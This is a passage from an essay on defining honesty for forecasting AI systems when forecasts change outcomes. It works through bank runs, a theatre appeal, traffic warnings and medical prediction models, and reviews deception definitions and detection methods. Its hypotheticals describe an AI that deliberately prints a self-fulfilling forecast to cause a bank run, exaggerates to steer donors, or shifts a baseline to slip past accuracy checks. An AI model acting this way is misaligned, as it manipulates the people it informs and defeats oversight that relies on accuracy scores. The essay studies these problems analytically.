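Heitzig does not try to stop the answer from changing what happens, arguing that people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. His rule treats a run and no run alike, unlike the exponential scoring rules that favour one outcome.

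But a small difference in the baseline can have a large effect, as it did when the AI kept adjusting a single forecast. The two weaker banks in the table start two percentage points apart but end up with 29% and 78% chances of a run.

An AI that wanted the second outcome could get it without choosing among self-consistent forecasts. If it overstated the first bank's baseline as 61% instead of 59%, the rule would lead to that outcome. To catch this, the newspaper would have to print nothing about many similar banks and count how many had runs. It would need about 2,400 such banks to estimate the baseline with a standard error of one percentage point.

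## Telling informing apart from steering

The remedies so far change how a speaker earns its score, how it learns from that score, or what form its answer takes, but not the predictive definition of honesty. By that definition, telling readers that the theatre's appeal is certain to succeed is still five times as honest as giving them the accurate forecast of 60%.

To see where the exaggeration gets its credit, let q₀ be the event's chance if the speaker says nothing and q₁ its chance after the message. The listener's forecast moves from b to bₘ, and the expected Brier loss falls by

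[(b − q₀)² − (bₘ − q₁)²] + [q₀(1 − q₀) − q₁(1 − q₁)].

The first bracket is the fall in error, and the second is the fall in unpredictability. If the message can't affect the event, q₀ equals q₁ and the second bracket is zero. The table splits the improvement into these two parts for a reader who starts at 50% and believes whatever the newspaper prints. The traffic jam row refers to the earlier example, in which drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy.

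| Forecast | Chance with no forecast | Chance after the forecast | Fall in error | Fall in unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal succeeds, 60% | 55% | 60% | +0.0025 | +0.0075 | +0.010 |
| Appeal succeeds, 100% | 55% | 80% | −0.0375 | +0.0875 | +0.050 |
| Traffic jam, 60% | 70% | 60% | +0.0400 | −0.0300 | +0.010 |
| Bank run, 10% | 20% | 10% | +0.0900 | +0.0700 | +0.160 |
| Bank run, 90% | 20% | 90% | +0.0900 | +0.0700 | +0.160 |

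The exaggerated forecast leaves the reader with a larger error than before, and earns net credit only because the extra donations make the result easier to predict. The traffic warning is accurate and removes all of the reader's error. But drivers who heed it bring the chance of a jam closer to one half, which makes the outcome harder to predict and cancels three quarters of the warning's credit.

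### Being right without informing anyone

A speaker can improve a listener's accuracy in at least four ways that teach the listener nothing. One is to make the world simpler, as the newspaper's AI does when it causes a bank run. Companies can do this too. *Performative Power* (2022) describes how a firm with enough influence over a population can steer it towards data the firm prefers, instead of learning to predict the population as it is.

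The speaker can also make the listener more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Similarly, an assistant that recommends the same café every morning could raise the chance that you go there from 50% to 95%. Your expected loss when you forecast whether you will go would fall from 0.25 to about 0.05, though you would know no more about cafés.

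A speaker can lower its audience's average forecasting loss without changing any event, by drawing attention to easy questions. If a newspaper gets its readers to stop forecasting events with a 50% chance and start forecasting events with a 98% chance, their average loss can fall from 0.25 to 0.02. This changes the weights w(x) in the forecast-improvement formula. Fixing the questions in advance prevents the problem, but that is easier in an experiment than for an assistant whose users decide what to ask.

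Finally, the speaker can act after making the statement. For example, an AI could announce a successful appeal and then buy the remaining tickets. A speaker can do this even if nobody reads its forecasts.

### Promises and threats

A patron tells the theatre's director that she will cover any shortfall in the appeal. This raises the chance of success from 55% to 100%, and the director's forecast rises with it. The patron has made the outcome predictable and will act afterwards to make her words true, which fits the description of steering. Yet nobody would call her dishonest unless she broke her word.

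Suppose instead that she says only that the appeal is certain to succeed, then pays the shortfall in secret. The director's forecast is just as accurate, but the patron has presented her own plan as a fact about the donors. King and Mertens explain the difference by noting that a prediction should fit the world, whereas someone who makes a promise undertakes to make the world fit the words. They argue that if everyone involved knows a "prediction" exists only to bring about its outcome, the concept of prediction no longer applies. A prophecy can therefore be deliberately self-fulfilling only if somebody else doesn't realise that this is its purpose.

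A predictive definition can capture this difference if it includes the right questions, such as how next year's appeal will do if the patron moves away. The director can answer that correctly after the open promise, but after the secret payment she will overestimate how much the other donors will give. The secret payment therefore makes her forecasts of later appeals worse, even though it improves her forecast of this one.

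But disclosing the influence doesn't always remove it. The newspaper could announce that its AI chose to print 90% for the bank and that 10% would also have come true. Depositors would still have reason to withdraw their money, because each expects the others to.

Threats are harder to judge by accuracy. "Pay me by Friday or I will tell your depositors that the bank is failing" is a conditional forecast about the speaker's own behaviour. If the bank pays, nobody finds out whether the speaker was bluffing. A sincere threat leaves the bank well informed, but it is still wrong because it is coercive, and making it more accurate would not change that.

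### Counting only the error

The simplest fix is to drop the second bracket and judge a message by the listener's error alone. The exaggeration then counts as dishonest, since it leaves an error of 0.04, and the traffic warning counts as fully honest. Boeken and colleagues showed that this error can be estimated from outcomes over many comparable cases.

But the bank forecasts of 10% and 90% still get the same credit, and no measure of accuracy after publication can distinguish them, because each is accurate if published.

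A listener's error can also fall because the world moves towards what the listener already believed. For example, a depositor might wrongly think that a bank run has a 90% chance when the chance is 20%. If the AI publishes a forecast of 90% and this raises the chance to 90%, the depositor's squared error drops from 0.49 to zero without any change in belief. The AI gets as much credit as if it had corrected the mistake, although the depositor has learned nothing.

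### Comparing with the world in which nobody spoke

A counterfactual oracle's score depends on what happens when nobody reads its forecast. If we define honesty by the same comparison, the exaggerated forecast does even worse. The appeal has a 55% chance of succeeding without a forecast, so printing 100% has a squared error of 0.2025.

Judging a forecast's honesty by what would have happened without it gives the wrong result for the traffic warning. Without a forecast, the chance of a jam is 70%, so the accurate forecast of 60% counts as ten points off. The speaker would count as most honest for printing 70%, but doing so would change the chance of a jam to 55%, leaving drivers who relied on the forecast 15 points out. Every promise that changes the speaker's behaviour also fails this test. The patron's promise, for example, describes an outcome that happens only because she spoke.

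This comparison does separate the two bank forecasts. If the chance of a run is 20% when the newspaper prints nothing, a forecast of 10% has an error of 0.01 and a forecast of 90% has an error of 0.49. The 10% forecast has the smaller error because the bank starts out fairly safe. For the weaker bank, which has a 61% chance of a run when nothing is printed, a forecast of 90% has an error of 0.08 and a forecast of 10% has an error of 0.26, so the forecast that would cause a run counts as more honest than the one that would prevent it.

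### Adding the speaker's intention

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the formal version as three conditions. A speaker deceives a target about a proposition if:

1. the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision,
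2. the target falsely believes the proposition, and
3. the speaker does not believe it.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour alone. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

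Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats. An opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness and gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent believes it is strong and stays away, so the signaller gets 2. If the opponent were going to stay away regardless, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The opponent's belief is false and the signaller doesn't share it, so all three conditions hold.

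The theatre's AI meets them too. Suppose donors were guaranteed to give as much as they do after a forecast of 100%. The chance of success would be fixed at 80%, and the AI would score best by printing 80%. It prints 100% to change what donors do, and it doesn't believe the number. The false belief has to be about the chance of success. If it were about success itself, the AI would deceive people only on the one occasion in five when the appeal fails. The traffic warning doesn't count as deception, because drivers end up with a true belief even if the AI meant to keep them off the road.

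An AI that prints 90% for the bank because it wants a run also passes. Its intention is bad, but the depositors' belief about the risk is true. Keeping only the first condition would catch this AI, but also anyone who sincerely warns people in the hope that they will act.

A developer might try to avoid judging intentions by training the speaker as if it had no influence. This made the signaller honest in the signalling game. In a second game, the target bets on a number that only the speaker can see. The speaker gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. Here the same training taught the speaker nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the target. Sahbane and colleagues did better with a *shield*, a check during training that rejects any policy meeting the three conditions. The shield found the best honest policy in both games,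 but it had to examine every possible situation and needed a safe policy to start from.

### Asking what the listener would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both terms by a statement's effect on the listener, without reference to the speaker's mental states. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* for a question or choice if they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and have had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a listener's beliefs away from those they would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

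Semi-ideal conditions don't require the person to reason well. Tarsney wants a test that researchers could carry out and that doesn't let developers decide what people ought to believe. Exaggerating the health benefits of exercise might lead people to do what is good for them, but it fails this test if they wouldn't endorse the resulting belief.

The traffic warning passes easily, because a driver who knew everything about the road would still endorse taking another route. The exaggerated forecast is less clear, because the verdict depends on how we measure a reader's distance from the fully informed view. Once the newspaper has printed 100%, a fully informed reader would put the appeal's chance of success at 80%. If the forecast moves a reader from 50% to 100%, the distance from 80% shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20, so by that measure the exaggeration isn't deceptive. Tarsney also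 suggests measuring distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the error part of the log score. By that measure, a reader who is certain of success is infinitely far from 80%, so the exaggeration is deceptive.

Looking at choices gives a clearer answer about the builder who starts work because success seems certain. If the builder wouldn't have accepted a 20% risk of not being paid, the forecast was manipulative.

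The endorsement test has the same problem as the others in the bank example. Once the newspaper has printed 90%, a fully informed depositor would endorse withdrawing, because the other depositors are about to withdraw. Each depositor's choice passes the test, even though all of them would have preferred the newspaper to print 10%. A credible threat also seems to pass, because the victim may be right to pay. The test could rule out both cases if it applied to the speaker's choice of message. For the bank, that would mean asking the depositors as a group which forecast they would want published. That question has a good answer when nearly everyone wants the same outcome, but not in an election, where voters want different outcomes.

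Tarsney estimates that testing a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and instead proposes training *defensive systems* to add context to AI-generated statements. Such a system could attach a note to the bank forecast explaining that other forecasts would also have come true.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

An honest prediction can do harm even when nobody is trying to steer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients the model rates most likely to survive. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment.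 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients radiotherapy was helping.

The following figures are invented to show the mechanism, with equal numbers of patients in each group.

| Tumour | Survival with treatment | Survival without | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

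Average survival falls from 50% to 40%. Hospitals often judge such models by *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the groups has widened. The average Brier loss also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a substantial set of models behaves this way, harming patients while their discrimination holds steady or improves. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They used no patient data, but in simulations the problem appeared without extreme treatment effects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that takes over the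 work of the lungs. If a model excludes stem-cell transplant patients because it predicts that fewer than 10% will survive, their survival may get worse, and nobody will notice if better machines could have saved them.

A calibration check would at first flag the radiotherapy model, because it forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatment in a way that affects outcomes. Good calibration throughout is therefore a sign that the model is useless for decisions. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%. That forecast is self-consistent, so the model counts as honest by that standard, and its Brier loss falls further, to 0.20, even though the patients still go untreated.

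Useful forecasts often turn out wrong because people act on them. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that medical tests exist so that people can act to prevent the bad outcomes they predict. A woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation may have her breast tissue removed to prevent cancer from developing there. A hospital that kept only the prediction models with the best accuracy after deployment might discard the ones that had helped most.

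The radiotherapy model's forecasts were honest, but they predicted who would survive longest, while the doctors needed to know who would gain from treatment. A conditional forecast, giving each group's survival rates with and without radiotherapy, would have provided that information. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to a random selection of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such a trial measures benefit directly, regardless of the model's accuracy.

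### Does honesty include not manipulating people?

Some AI developers treat non-manipulation as part of honesty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists non-deception and non-manipulation among the properties of an honest AI and says they are probably the most important ones. It defines deception as attempting to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening, and manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. OpenAI puts "avoiding steering users with an agenda" under the heading "Seek the truth together" in its summary of how its models should behave.

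One argument for this view is that a depositor who reads that a bank run is 90% likely assumes the number reflects the state of the bank. If several predictions would each have come true once stated, and the AI picked this one because it wanted a run, the depositor has good reason to feel deceived, even though the number was right. Another argument is that a standard prohibiting only inaccurate statements lets a capable speaker look for accurate ones that have the effect it wants.

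*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, which it describes as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. On this view, an honesty standard would cover only part of manipulation.

Keeping accuracy and manipulation separate has practical advantages. An accuracy standard is useful because people can check statements against outcomes without first agreeing on which kinds of influence are legitimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers dispute how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Adding manipulation to the standard would bring this dispute into every measurement. It would also obscure the difference between two problems that need different remedies, since better calibration does not prevent threats.

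Evans and colleagues suggested that a narrow standard can still catch manipulation, because users can ask an AI that reliably avoids falsehoods whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. Tarsney replies that people reading advertisements or political messages usually can't ask follow-up questions, that many wouldn't think to, and that a capable AI could discourage them or give an answer that misleads without being plainly false. The first objection applies to anyone reading a printed forecast. But a regulator could question the AI on readers' behalf, and whether a different forecast would also have come true is a question with a definite answer.

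The separate treatment is more convincing for measurement. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same error, so to fault only one of them, we need information about how the AI chose it or how the forecast affected the bank. That information is just as hard to get if we call it part of honesty. But calling a speaker honest affects how much people trust it. A newspaper that advertised its AI as honest because of its low Brier loss would encourage depositors to assume that the AI had no agenda, which a low Brier loss cannot establish.
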